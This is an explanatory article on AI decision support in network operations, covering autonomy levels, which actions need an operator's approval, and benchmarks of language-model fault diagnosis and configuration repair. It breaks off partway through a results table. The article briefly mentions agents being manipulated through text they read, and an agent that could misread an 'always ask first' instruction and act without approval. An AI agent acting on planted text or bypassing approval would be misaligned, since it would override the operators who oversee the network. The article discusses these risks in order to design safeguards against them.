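# Decision support in AI-driven network operations: presenting recommendations to operators and deciding when to act automatically

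## Network operations and the component that recommends actions

Decision support in network operations is the use of software to propose repairs and other changes to a communications network. Telecom companies use it on their mobile and broadband networks, and cloud companies use it on the networks inside and between their data centres. The decision-support component of a network management system turns a diagnosis ("this cable is faulty") into one or more proposed actions ("stop using it"). A person may then carry out the action or approve it for the system to carry out, or the system may act automatically.

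### What a network operations centre does

A network operations centre is the team that supervises and repairs a network, usually round the clock. It works from telemetry, the stream of measurements that network equipment sends out, such as how many packets (small units of data) a port has sent, received and discarded, how long packets take to arrive, and how busy a device is. When a measurement crosses a threshold or a device loses contact with its neighbour, the management system raises an alarm. The operator on duty opens a ticket, a running record of one problem and the work done on it, then diagnoses what failed and which services are affected. The repair is often a configuration change, meaning new settings on one or more devices. For familiar faults, the operator follows a runbook, a written procedure.

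A single fault usually produces several alarms. If a cable breaks, the devices at both ends raise alarms, the routing software that ran across the cable logs lost neighbours, and applications further away begin to time out. The operator has to recognise all of this as one event, often while other events are going on. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes telemetry, tickets, runbooks and dashboards that have grown faster over the last decade than the teams that maintain them. According to the paper, operators have more tools to consult and face more frequent network changes and more interruptions from alerts and handovers.

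Speed was an early argument for automating. The reasons companies gave in 2018, as listed in the white paper *Autonomous Networks* (2019) from TM Forum, the telecom industry's main association for operations standards, include new technology that needs faster operations than manual processes allow and settings that have to change more often than people can change them. In TM Forum's later survey of 125 people at 80 companies, *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, the top reasons were lower operating cost, automatic fault detection and repair, and simpler work for staff.

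The same survey article attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during changes, and adds that some companies think they could resolve 95% of trouble tickets without people. It gives no data for the first claim, and the second is an estimate of what a high degree of automation would achieve. The reasoning behind both is partly sound, since software does not mistype addresses as a tired operator might, but it can apply a wrong decision to many devices before anyone notices.

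### One fault, from measurement to repair

In an example data centre with 32 racks of servers, each rack has a switch with four links, one to each of four routers (A, B, C and D) that join the racks together. Each link carries up to 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), so a rack has 400 Gb/s of capacity to the rest of the data centre. The link between rack 7 and router B starts to lose one packet in a thousand.

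Losing one packet in a thousand can slow an application by far more than a thousandth, because the sender has to transmit the lost data again and the most common transport protocols treat loss as a sign of congestion and slow down.

The system can propose to drain the link, which means moving traffic off it so that a technician can take it out of service. Or it can propose to drain the whole of router B. The two actions leave this much capacity:

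| Action | Rack 7 | Each other rack | All 32 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 Gb/s, a quarter of it unreliable | 400 Gb/s | 12,800 Gb/s |
| Drain the link | 300 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s | 12,700 Gb/s |
| Drain router B | 300 Gb/s | 300 Gb/s | 9,600 Gb/s |

The two actions have the same effect on rack 7 but different effects on the other 31 racks. This is why engineers talk about an action's blast radius, which is how much of the network, or how many customers, a wrong action can harm. Suppose rack 12 has already lost its link to router D and is sending 250 Gb/s over its three remaining links. Draining router B reduces its capacity to 200 Gb/s, so a fifth of its traffic can't get through and the repair does more damage than the original fault.

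Draining the router can still be justified. If a circuit board inside router B is failing, rack 7 is only the first rack affected, and draining one link leaves the faulty board in service.

*Definition of Data Centre Networks autonomic level* (2025), a report from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), divides fault handling into five tasks: setting the intent (what the network should achieve), awareness, analysis, decision-making and execution. For the link to rack 7, these tasks are as follows.

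1. The management system compares the counters at the two ends. Router B has sent a million packets and the switch has received 999,000. The company's limit is one lost packet in ten thousand, so this is a fault.

2. The system looks for the cause. ETSI's analysis task covers faults between parts of the network, faults among the devices in one part, and faults inside a single device, down to a board, a processor or an optical module (the plug that turns electrical signals into light). If the light arriving at rack 7 is weak and router B's other ports are clean, the module or the fibre is the likely culprit. Losses on neighbouring ports would point to the board.

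3. The decision-support component draws up candidate actions. ETSI's examples are moving or isolating traffic, taking ports or devices offline, and undoing a recent change. Here the candidates are the two drains, plus leaving the link in use until a technician arrives.

4. The component ranks them. ETSI suggests two tests: whether the action solves the problem, and what else it does to the network. A digital twin, a software copy of the network, lets the system try each action before anyone touches the equipment. With weak light on one link and no other losses, draining the link comes first.

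5. Somebody or something acts. Under advice only, the operator reads the proposal and carries it out by hand. In a semi-automated action the system prepares the drain and waits for the operator's approval, while in a fully automated one it goes ahead without prior approval, whether or not the operator can still stop it.

6. The system measures again. Has the traffic moved, are rack 7's three other links coping, have the losses stopped? If the answer is no, it may need a rollback, a return to the state before the change.

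Engineers call a system a closed loop when it goes through the whole cycle with no person in between. The last step closes the loop. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-loop automation" for software that runs a predefined sequence without correcting itself from the results. A script that drains a link and then exits is fully automated but open-loop, because it can't respond if the losses continue.

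### Where the recommendations come from

Steps 2 to 4 can rest on quite different kinds of software, and the kind matters for how an operator can check the result.

The oldest kind of recommender is the fixed rule. For example, an engineer might write a rule that proposes draining a link if it loses more than one packet in ten thousand for five minutes and the rack has three other working links. Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do, but it covers only what its author foresaw. If a board in router B were failing, the rule would propose draining one link after another and never propose draining the router.

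An optimiser starts with a model of the network, including its links, capacities and current traffic, and an explicit objective, such as putting the least traffic at risk while keeping every link below 80% full. It then calculates which action best meets the objective. It would catch the problem at rack 12 if the model records that rack 12 is missing a link.

A trained model learns from past incidents. Given the loss counts, light levels and temperatures, it might estimate an 85% chance that an optical module is faulty. It can pick up patterns that nobody has written down, but it is harder to inspect than a rule and depends on the current fault resembling past ones.

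Language-model agents are the newest source of recommendations. An agent is a large language model connected to tools. It keeps track of a task over several steps, chooses which tool to use next and carries out a plan, in some systems with human approval at certain points. Agents have the advantage of being able to use text. Bilal and colleagues note that much of the context for a repair is in work orders, manuals and handover notes, which the other kinds of software mostly cannot use. For example, an agent could find last week's ticket about a different module on the same board of router B, query the neighbouring ports, and propose acting on the router instead of the link. Bilal and colleagues also list the risks of incorrect diagnoses, outdated evidence, unsafe use of tools, and manipulation through text that the agent reads.

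Zhang and colleagues advise against ranking these methods with rules at the bottom and agents at the top. An optimiser is easier to audit than a trained model and keeps more strictly to its constraints on some tasks, while a trained model is faster or handles new conditions better on others. Older methods also stay in use alongside newer ones, and many systems combine them. For example, a trained model might estimate the cause, an optimiser work out the capacity, and an agent assemble the evidence for the operator.

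NVIDIA's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* sorts problems into three kinds: familiar problems with a known solution, problems with a known solution that the telco wants to improve on, and new problems. NVIDIA, which sells software for agents, gives them a role in all three. But a plain rule or runbook will often handle the first kind, and an optimiser can handle much of the second, so the case for an agent is strongest for new problems.

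Operators also have the least experience to draw on when checking answers to those problems. Bilal and colleagues reviewed 185 publications and other records and found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and help with diagnosis. The evidence is much less complete for agents that change configurations and run closed loops. There is therefore considerably more research to support letting an agent suggest a drain than letting it perform one.

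### Fast loops and slow loops

Responses to network problems take different amounts of time. When a link fails outright, routers can switch to a precomputed backup path within tens of milliseconds. Controllers that spread traffic over the available links respond in seconds or minutes. Deciding whether to take a router out of service and when to send a technician can take an hour.

Language models are better suited to network decisions that can be made slowly. A model needs seconds to produce an answer, and longer if it has to query tools first, while a full 100 Gb/s link carries more than 12 gigabytes every second. Delay can also make a control loop unstable. If the system acts on an outdated measurement, it may move traffic off a link that has since emptied, overload another link, and then have to move the traffic back. A language model may also answer the same question differently each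 time, so engineers can't rely on advance testing as much as they can with a deterministic controller, which always gives the same output for the same input.

The language model therefore usually has a supervisory role, in which it proposes an action or adjusts a goal and conventional software does the rest. Zhang and colleagues find this division in recent systems and industry prototypes, where language models help to gather evidence and candidate procedures, while specialised controllers, checks and authorisation mechanisms govern execution. For rack 7, the agent would submit "drain the link to router B". A controller would check that the other three links can carry the load, raise the routing cost of the faulty link so that traffic moves to other paths, wait for the link to empty, and then shut the port.

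The check has to happen at that moment because another of rack 7's links may have failed while the agent was reading tickets. The proposal would then depend on capacity that no longer exists.

### The levels of autonomous networks

Telecom companies describe how automated their networks are on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. TM Forum maintains the scale, which resembles the one for self-driving cars. According to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained*, TM Forum scores awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent at each level. The levels differ in whether people, the system or both do each of these. Verdict's *Level 4 automation will dramatically improve telco networks* describes the middle levels in the same terms.

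ETSI's 2025 report has levels of its own for data-centre networks, with a separate description for troubleshooting. Side by side, the two scales look like this:

| Level | TM Forum's scale | ETSI's levels for a data-centre fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation: people do the work, with some help in monitoring | No such level |
| 1 | Assisted operation: tools take over some repetitive tasks | People find the fault and make the repair by hand |
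| 2 | Partial autonomy: the system executes; people and system share monitoring and analysis | The system identifies the fault; people devise the repair, choose it and run it with scripts |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the system monitors; people and system share the remedy | The system offers prepared repairs; a person chooses; the system carries out the choice |
| 4 | High autonomy: the system monitors, analyses, decides and executes; people still take part in setting goals | The system generates repairs and simulates them; a person decides with its help and can undo the repair with one click |
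| 5 | Full autonomy: the system also sets the goals | People are normally outside the process |

The Level 4 rows differ on who chooses between draining the link and draining router B, which is the point that matters most to an operator. On TM Forum's scale the system chooses, while in ETSI's description a person does.

ETSI's *ENI Definition of Categories for AI Application to Networks* (2019) has six categories, from manual operation to a fully autonomic system, which roughly match TM Forum's six levels. The document is unclear about who makes decisions in Category 3. One table assigns most decisions to machines, while another leaves analysis and decision-making to the operator. The document also describes a separate range, from AI that only recommends changes to AI that performs them, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

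A single number also hides unevenness within a system, which may diagnose very well but have no permission to change anything. Zhang and colleagues prefer to describe a system along five separate dimensions, including how much authority people have delegated to it.

### Where companies stood in 2026

TM Forum's March 2026 report put most companies between Levels 2 and 3, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks, says TM Forum*. In the report's survey of 125 people, 21% placed their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier, a rise equivalent to two or three respondents.

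Other estimates are lower. Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, which uses results from TM Forum's own evaluation tool, puts most companies at Level 1 to 2 across all parts of the network and all kinds of work. Fierce Network also cites an Accenture study that places 79% of companies at Level 0 or 1. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a study with TM Forum, 6% of companies say they run highly autonomous networks, and 22% are projected to do so in three years.

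In Bain's data, from 45 companies that have assessed themselves since 2024, fault management averages 2.7 and change management, the adjustment of equipment and settings, averages 1.9. Companies seem to have automated finding faults more than acting on them. Draining a link belongs to both categories, because it remedies a fault by changing the configuration of a working network. The average for all tested uses rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7, but companies choose which uses to test and have an incentive to pick their best.

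A claim to Level 4 nearly always concerns one use case, meaning one kind of work in one part of the network. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* allows for this because it applies to "a network, or part of a network". Two China Mobile subsidiaries have validated scores of 4.0 for fault management in their IP networks. Vodafone gives itself 3.4 for fault and incident management, according to GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real*.

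Telefónica has individual use cases at Level 4 years before it expects the whole company to get there. TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* lists the 12 use cases it had at Level 4 in Spain, Germany and Brazil at the end of 2025. One detects and resolves weaknesses in the Spanish IP network, and another plans where to lay fibre. The company aims for an average level of 3.75 by 2028 and does not expect to reach Level 4 as a whole before 2030. Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* explains that the average is a weighted score over six parts of the network and over planning, testing, deployment and operations.

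Even a single use case may only partly reach Level 4. Digital Nasional Berhad, which runs a 5G network in Malaysia, obtained a Level 4 validation for faults in its radio network, but the validation covers only three of the five fault categories in TM Forum's assessment. The company told Voice&Data that those three account for 98% of daily incidents (*Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*). That figure does not measure how many customers the remaining 2% affect.

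It is unclear how strict the scoring is. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too general, and is revising it. TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025), on the radio network of the Philippine company Globe, contains a small example. One requirement was that the system use "intelligent models" to predict when a fault will occur. For security faults, Globe's system looks up a certificate's stored expiry date and warns the operator in advance. The reviewers accepted this as meeting the requirement.

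## Deciding which actions need an operator's approval

A network company has to decide which actions its decision-support component may take without an operator's approval. The same component may propose actions as different as rereading a counter, draining a link and restarting a router, so one rule can't cover them all. The company therefore lists every action the component can propose, groups similar actions into classes, and decides whether each class should be advice only, semi-automated or fully automated.

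### Listing and grouping the actions

Runbooks and the past year's tickets cover most of the actions the component might take. The rest can be found by checking its account's permissions, which often allow more than people expect. An account that can shut one port can usually shut any port, and an agent that can type commands on a router can do almost anything to it. If there are too many possible actions to list, the company has to narrow the permissions before it can decide which actions need approval.

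Two actions belong in the same class if a mistake in either would do about the same harm and the same checks would catch it. A usable class therefore needs conditions as well as the name of an action. "Drain a link" covers both rack 7's link to router B, which rack 7 can do without, and rack 12's, which rack 12 needs. A usable class would be "drain one link between a rack and a router if the rack's remaining links can carry its current traffic."

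Small actions can also add up to a large one. If the component drains router B's 32 links one at a time, the result is the same as draining the whole router. The class therefore needs a limit on how many links may be out of service at once.

A company can divide the actions into too many classes. If the component proposes 400 drains a year, 4 classes would give the company about 100 cases in each from which to judge the recommendations, but 40 classes would give it about 10, which is too few to tell whether good results came from skill or luck. Any action that fits no class should be advice only.

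### When nobody answers

Some systems announce an action, start a countdown and go ahead unless the operator objects. On the screen this can look just like a request for approval, with the same proposal and the same two buttons. But if nobody answers, the system goes ahead, whereas a semi-automated action doesn't happen without approval. The countdown is therefore a form of fully automated action.

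Suppose the system proposes draining rack 7's link at 03:10, while the only operator is on the phone about a power failure. If the drain needs approval, the link keeps losing packets until the operator is free. If the system instead acts after a five-minute countdown, it drains the link at 03:15 without anyone having looked at the proposal.

A countdown, which lets an action go ahead unless the operator stops it in time, suits actions that are easy to reverse and for which a delay would do more harm than a mistake. It has to last longer than the operator needs to check the proposal. Even then, it can be too short during a large incident, when many proposals arrive at once. If ten arrive together with five-minute countdowns and each takes two minutes to check, the operator can check only two before the other eight go ahead unchecked. The company can let only one countdown run at a time, but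 that delays the remaining proposals.

The system can also pass an unanswered request to a second person after a few minutes. The action remains semi-automated, and the delay is limited as long as the second person answers.

### Automating the diagnosis but not the action

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. For rack 7, the three ways of handling an action compare as follows:

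| Stage | Work on rack 7's link | Advice only | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Read loss counters and light levels | System | System | System |
| Analysing it | Trace the loss to an optical module | System | System | System |
| Choosing an action | Pick one of the two drains, or wait | Person, with a proposal | Person, by approving or rejecting | System |
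| Acting | Move the traffic and shut the port | Person | System | System |

The first two rows are the same in all three columns. A system can be highly automated in diagnosis while operators carry out every action, because reading and analysing measurements barely affects the network. A wrong diagnosis wastes the operator's time but doesn't interrupt traffic until someone acts on it. This fits Bain's finding that companies score higher for fault management than for change management.

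The table also shows that advice only and semi-automated action differ little, because a person chooses the action in both. With semi-automation, the system carries out the chosen action, so a tired operator can't shut the wrong port by mistyping a command. But the operator also loses the minutes of manual work in which they might have noticed that the proposal was wrong.

Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale for the choosing stage. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a large step for a network company, because the computer can then act when the operator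 is absent.

The stages are less separate in practice than in the model. If the analysis reports weak light on rack 7's link and leaves out the errors on router B's neighbouring ports, almost any operator will approve draining the link. The operator formally makes the decision, but the analysis has left only one sensible option.

Parasuraman and colleagues set the level of automation for each stage by first considering its effects on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The effects on the operator are easy to overlook when sorting actions one at a time. Automating a routine drain may be right in each case, but automating all of them leaves operators with only the difficult cases and little practice for handling them.

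### ETSI's recommendation and management modes

*Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); System Architecture* (2019), an ETSI standard for AI in network management, applies the same class-by-class approach. It describes an ENI system, which analyses a network and sends recommendations or commands to another system, called the assisted system. In the example data centre, the assisted system could be the controller that manages the routers and switches. The entity designated to act on the assisted system's behalf can be the operator or software, such as a management system, a controller or an orchestrator (a program that coordinates changes across many devices).

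An ENI system has two modes. In recommendation mode, it proposes actions that the assisted system can ignore. In management mode, it sends decisions and commands for the assisted system to implement. Every ENI system must support recommendation mode. Management mode is optional, as is a mixed mode that uses one mode for some classes of decisions and the other for the rest. In ETSI's example, a designated entity verifies the recommendations in one category, then moves only that category to management mode.

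The default start-up sequence is cautious:

1. The ENI system starts in recommendation mode for all decisions, because it hasn't yet learned about the network or the operator's preferences.

2. It asks the designated entity what the assisted system can do and which requirements apply, such as regulatory policies.

3. It asks whether the designated entity wants help with any types of decisions. If not, it only observes and learns.

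4. If so, it asks which mode to use for each class of decisions, and confirms when that mode is ready.

The company with 32 racks might choose management mode for draining single links and recommendation mode for draining routers. The ENI system may later request a change to the mode of a class, but the designated entity decides whether to allow it.

Decisions that the company forgot to classify are a weak point. ETSI allows the ENI system to have a default mode for them. In ETSI's example, a user has specified how to handle best-effort traffic, which has no guaranteed quality, but not prioritised traffic. The default then applies to the prioritised traffic, which the customer probably cares about more. The company can change the default and would do well to set it to recommendation mode, since the standard doesn't specify which mode to use for unlisted classes.

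The 2019 text is also inconsistent about whether the assisted system can refuse a command. According to a note in the introductory overview, the assisted system or its designated entity accepts what the ENI system offers in management mode. In the description of the modes, however, commands are "subject to the approval" of that system or entity. The formal requirements also allow either one to reject a command, but it must then notify the ENI system. The requirements should prevail, because ETSI marks the overview as informative. The note also refers to requirements 15 and 16, although the list stops at 14, so the note may be left over from an earlier draft.

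A December 2024 draft of the fourth version of ETSI's *Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI); System Architecture* (2024) keeps both the approval clause and the start in recommendation mode. It weakens the note, so that the assisted system is now "expected" to accept commands in management mode. Acceptance is then normal but refusal is still possible, which removes most of the contradiction. The final text of version 4.1.1 may differ, so a company that wants to rely on this wording would need to compare the two.

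Neither text requires a person to give the approval. If a controller accepts each command after a quick capacity check, the command has the approval ETSI asks for, even though no operator has seen it. Management mode can therefore be either semi-automated or fully automated, depending on who or what approves the commands. A company buying a system with a "management mode subject to approval" should ask who or what gives that approval.

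Separately from approval, ETSI allows an ENI system to take part in real-time decisions only if the assisted system already has AI in its own control loop. Otherwise, the ENI system's recommendations and commands are limited to slower decisions.

### What the system can read and change

A mode determines who decides, but it leaves open what the software is able to touch. Bilal and colleagues cover this with an autonomy ladder for language-model agents. They define each rung *k* by three sets:

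*Aₖ = (read toolsₖ, write toolsₖ, gatesₖ)*

Read tools let the agent query the network and its records, and write tools let it prepare or make changes. Gates are checks that the agent can't bypass, such as a policy check, a person's approval or a rule that triggers a rollback. A controller that refuses any command without a valid approval is a gate, but an instruction to the agent to "always ask first" isn't, because the agent could misread it and act anyway.

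The ladder has four rungs. For rack 7, a company might fill them in like this:

| Rung | Read tools | Write tools | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | Tickets, runbooks, alarm summaries | None | Access to approved records only |
| Tool-grounded analyst | The same, plus live counters and light levels | None | A limit on queries to the switches |
| Write-limited planner | The same, plus spare capacity and current settings | Drafts a drain; may carry out a narrow set of actions | Capacity check and operator's approval |
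| Closed-loop controller | The same | Drains links and puts them back | Capacity check, limit on simultaneous drains, automatic rollback |

The third rung covers a wide range. Bilal and colleagues separate the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it. An agent that writes a drain request for the operator to copy is still only giving advice. If the agent can run the request once the operator approves it, the drain is semi-automated.

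In their review, Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated operational systems: 1 read-only copilot, 7 tool-grounded analysts, 5 write-limited planners and no closed-loop controller with broad, independently checked control. Four of the five planners carried out limited actions, but no evaluation followed a change from proposal through independent verification and execution to rollback. Thirteen systems are a small sample, and companies may run others that they haven't described in public. Still, the review contains no published evaluation of the full process that would support letting a language-model agent drain links without approval. The lack of such an evaluation matters less for a fixed rule that drains a link, because engineers can test the rule exhaustively.

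### Five criteria for assigning a class

Reversibility is how quickly and completely the company can return the network to its earlier state. Putting a drained link back into service takes minutes. Restoring a router's settings can take much longer, especially if the wrong change also cut the connection through which the management system reaches the router. Some harm, such as dropped calls, remains even after a perfect rollback.

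The blast radius should reflect the worst plausible case, because an average over past drains would hide a case like rack 12.

Whether an action should need approval depends partly on whether an operator can respond before the delay does serious harm. A rack can probably tolerate losing one packet in a thousand for some minutes, so there is time to ask. When a link fails outright, no approval process is fast enough. For cases in between, the company can estimate the financial cost of waiting and of acting wrongly, and compare the two.

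The quality of evidence depends on its source as well as its quantity. Bilal and colleagues treat signed configuration baselines as authoritative, runbooks and tickets as advisory, and chat logs or log entries that users can influence as untrusted. Untrusted material may suggest a hypothesis, but it must not be the basis for a change without an independent check. Age matters too, because a runbook may describe equipment that the company has since replaced. For rack 7, the loss counters and the weak light are separate measurements that point to the same fault, while last week's ticket about a similar module is only weak additional evidence.

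Novelty is how far the situation differs from cases in which the company has already checked the system's recommendations. For example, Router B may be running new software, or the loss may occur only at an unusual hour. The system's confidence is not a reliable measure of novelty, because a model can be 95% confident about a kind of fault that was not in its training data.

It is safer to let reversibility and blast radius limit how much automation a class of actions may have, and then to ask whether there is time for approval. Averaging the scores for all five criteria would be a mistake, because an action that nobody can undo would pass if it scored well on the other four. Evidence and novelty vary within a class, so the system has to check them in each case. For example, if the counters and the light level disagree, a drain that normally runs automatically should go to the operator for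 approval.

When an action is urgent, hard to reverse and far-reaching, none of the three assignments is good, and the company should look for a smaller action that gives it more time to decide. During an attack, for instance, it might slow suspicious traffic instead of blocking it.

### Eight actions sorted

The assignments below apply to the example data centre once the company has measured the recommendations in each class. Until then, actions that change the network on the component's recommendation should require an operator's approval, consistent with ETSI's cautious default.

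| Action | Reversible? | Blast radius | Time available | Evidence | Novelty | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read extra counters from a switch | Nothing to reverse | Slight load on one switch | Minutes | An alarm is enough | Low | Fully automated |
| Use a precomputed backup path after a link fails | In seconds | One link's traffic | Milliseconds | Clear: the signal is gone | Low | Fully automated |
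| Drain one link, if the others can carry the load | In minutes | One rack | Up to an hour | Strong if counters and light agree | Low | Fully automated |
| Drain a router | In minutes | All 32 racks | Minutes to an hour | Often indirect, such as errors on several ports | Medium | Semi-automated |
| Undo a configuration change from the past hour | Usually | As wide as the change | Minutes | Often only the timing | Medium | Semi-automated |
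| Slow traffic from suspected attackers | In seconds | May include real customers | Minutes | Mixed, as attackers can fake addresses | Medium | Fully automated, after a countdown |
| Install new software on a router | Slowly, and not always cleanly | One router, then all of that model | Days | Laboratory tests | High | Semi-automated |
| Change the routes announced to other networks | The setting is, the effects may linger | Potentially every customer | Hours | Depends on other companies' networks | High | Advice only |

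Draining a link and draining a router differ mainly in how much capacity a mistake would remove and how clearly the evidence identifies the fault. A single link's fault usually shows up in direct measurements at both ends, whereas the pattern across ports that suggests a failing board could also come from a faulty batch of modules. Draining the router by mistake would also remove a quarter of the data centre's capacity, which justifies taking a few minutes of an operator's time.

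Undoing a recent change is often less safe than it looks. The network worked before the change, which is a good reason to undo it, but later changes may depend on it. The fault may also have started shortly after the change by coincidence.

Installing new router software is not urgent, so the company loses little by asking an operator to approve it first. An automated system copies and installs the files more consistently than a person would, which is a reason to choose semi-automated action over advice alone. At first, each approval should cover only one router, because approving the whole fleet at once would repeat any mistake on many routers.

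The last row is debatable. Route announcements tell other networks where to send traffic for the company's customers, and Bilal and colleagues cite research showing that minor mistakes in this kind of routing policy can have system-wide effects. Entering the change manually forces an operator to work through it, but the operator may also mistype it. A company with good simulation tools could reasonably choose semi-automated action with two approvers instead.

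The table would have to change for another network. Many mobile masts depend on a single link, and draining that link disconnects every phone the mast serves. In a network with such masts, "drain one link" would need approval.

### Is an approved script enough?

A much simpler rule is to run an action automatically if the company has an approved script for it, and to send everything else to a person. This rule is easy to understand and audit, and it stops a language-model agent from running commands it has just made up.

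Suppose the company has scripts for six of the eight actions, all except slowing suspicious traffic and changing route announcements. The simple rule agrees with the table on four actions. Of the other four, it would allow draining routers, undoing configuration changes and installing new software without approval, but would require approval for slowing suspicious traffic, which the table handles with a countdown. If an engineer wrote a script for changing route announcements and a colleague approved it, those changes would become automatic too, although they would be no less dangerous.

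The rule fails because approving a script's steps does not establish that they suit the present fault. The script for draining a link may be flawless and still be the wrong remedy when a board in router B is failing, or when the link belongs to rack 12. Scripts also become outdated. Bilal and colleagues warn that runbooks lag behind changes in the systems they describe, and scripts based on those runbooks have the same problem.

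The rule works better as a minimum requirement. An action that changes the network should need an approved script to run automatically, but the script alone shouldn't be enough. Engineers can also build some of the criteria into the script. If the drain script first compares the rack's traffic with the capacity of its remaining links, it will stop at rack 12 and alert the operator.

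## Measuring how often the recommendations are right

Automating a class of actions only makes sense if the network company knows how often the decision-support component is right. A supplier may quote a single figure, such as "90% accurate", but that figure could describe any of four things:

- the diagnosis: the component finds the actual fault, such as a bad optical module on rack 7's link to router B
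- the action: it proposes a remedy that suits the fault, such as draining the link
- new faults: the action doesn't break anything else, for example by overloading rack 7's other links
- stopping: the component recommends nothing when the evidence is too thin.

A component can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the fibre is damaged but the component identifies the module as the cause, the diagnosis is wrong. Draining the link is still right, although the technician may bring the wrong spare part. If a board in router B is failing, the component may diagnose this correctly but wrongly propose draining only one link.

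Suppose the company tries the component on 100 faults. The component diagnoses 90 correctly and proposes a suitable action for 80, but 5 of those 80 actions would cause a new fault. The supplier can truthfully advertise 90% diagnostic accuracy, although only 75 of the recommendations would have repaired the network without causing a new fault.

### Finding the fault

Naming the type of fault is often easier than finding the device responsible. *PropLLM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnosis methods on 118 test cases from a physical Wi-Fi network with 21 devices. The cases covered normal operation and 11 types of fault. Every method with a language model used Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba.

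| Method | How it works | Right fault type | Right device ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Qwen3-8B answers at once | 57.6% | Not reported |
| XGBoost | Conventional trained model | 65.3% | Not reported |
| FAMOS | Trained model that combines several kinds of data | 86.1% | Not reported |
| BiAn | Qwen3-8B summarises the evidence, then reasons in steps | 87.3% | 70.1% |
| PropLLM | Qwen3-8B traces the fault back one device at a time | 91.2% | 74.8% |

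A language model on its own did worse than both conventional models. PropLLM did best, but its lead over BiAn in naming the fault type is only about five cases. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the competing methods around Qwen3-8B, so the table compares methods on equal terms but may understate how well the original versions perform.

PropLLM named the right type of fault in 97.7% of cases when it found the right device and in 70% when it chose the wrong one. Correct fault types on the wrong device count as successes in the fault-type column, but an operator who followed the recommendation would apply a sensible remedy to the wrong equipment. PropLLM was less likely to find the right device when the fault had spread further, ranking it first in 83% of cases with one or two steps of spread and in 57.5% with five or more, although only 20 cases were that long.

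The troubleshooting procedure can matter as much as the model. In *SADE*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 523 faults in emulated networks, which run network software on ordinary computers. They scored the agents with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses a cause or names a false one. GPT-5 scored 0.40 in a general-purpose loop of reasoning and queries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 in Anthropic's Claude Code agent and 0.77 when it followed SADE, a fixed procedure adapted from a troubleshooting method by the equipment maker Cisco. Both Claude scores come from the same model, so the 0.22 difference is due to how the agent worked.

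Tseng and colleagues developed SADE on one network design and tested it on others. The development set contained 36 of the benchmark's 54 kinds of fault, so the result is better evidence that SADE finds familiar faults in new networks than that it can handle new kinds of fault.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. It tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 48,000 runs on recorded faults in two cloud applications. In each run, a model received the alarms from one fault and had to rank three explanations. The best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, put the right location and type of fault first in 31% of cases on one application and 3.5% on the other, which has more components and more kinds of fault. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 0.1%, respectively.

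These scores aren't directly comparable with PropLLM's because Wu and colleagues trained PropLLM on earlier faults from the same Wi-Fi network, whereas Riddell and colleagues used general-purpose models with no such training. If a network company buys a component, the results will probably depend heavily on how much the supplier has adapted it to the company's equipment.

Riddell and colleagues also defined 16 kinds of reasoning error and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 records of the models' work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30. Four errors were most strongly associated with wrong answers: settling too early on one explanation, repeating steps without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and harder faults may cause both the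 reasoning errors and the wrong answers. Engineers can still look for these errors, for example when an agent settles on rack 7's weak light as the explanation without querying router B's other ports.

### Repairing the fault without causing another

A diagnosis test can't show whether a repair works. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models on repairs, using a benchmark called Cornetto. For its 231 scenarios, the researchers inserted configuration errors, such as a disabled link or a filter that blocks legitimate traffic, into networks of 20 to 754 devices. The model receives the network map, the configuration files and a list of what no longer works, and must name the faulty routers, explain the errors and write replacement settings.

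Cornetto then simulates the repaired network and compares its behaviour with that of the original, healthy one. The comparison covers requirements such as "router A can reach this address" and "this traffic must pass through router C". Two scores follow:

*fix score = repaired / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)*

*regression rate = newly broken / (repaired + still broken + newly broken)*

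For example, if 10 requirements are broken at the start and a model repairs 8 but breaks 2 others, its fix score is 8/12, or 67%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. A repair counts as a full success only if everything works again and nothing new is broken. These are the April 2026 results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Finding the faulty routers (F1) | Explaining the errors | Fix score | Regression rate | Full success |
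|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.5% | 76.8% | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
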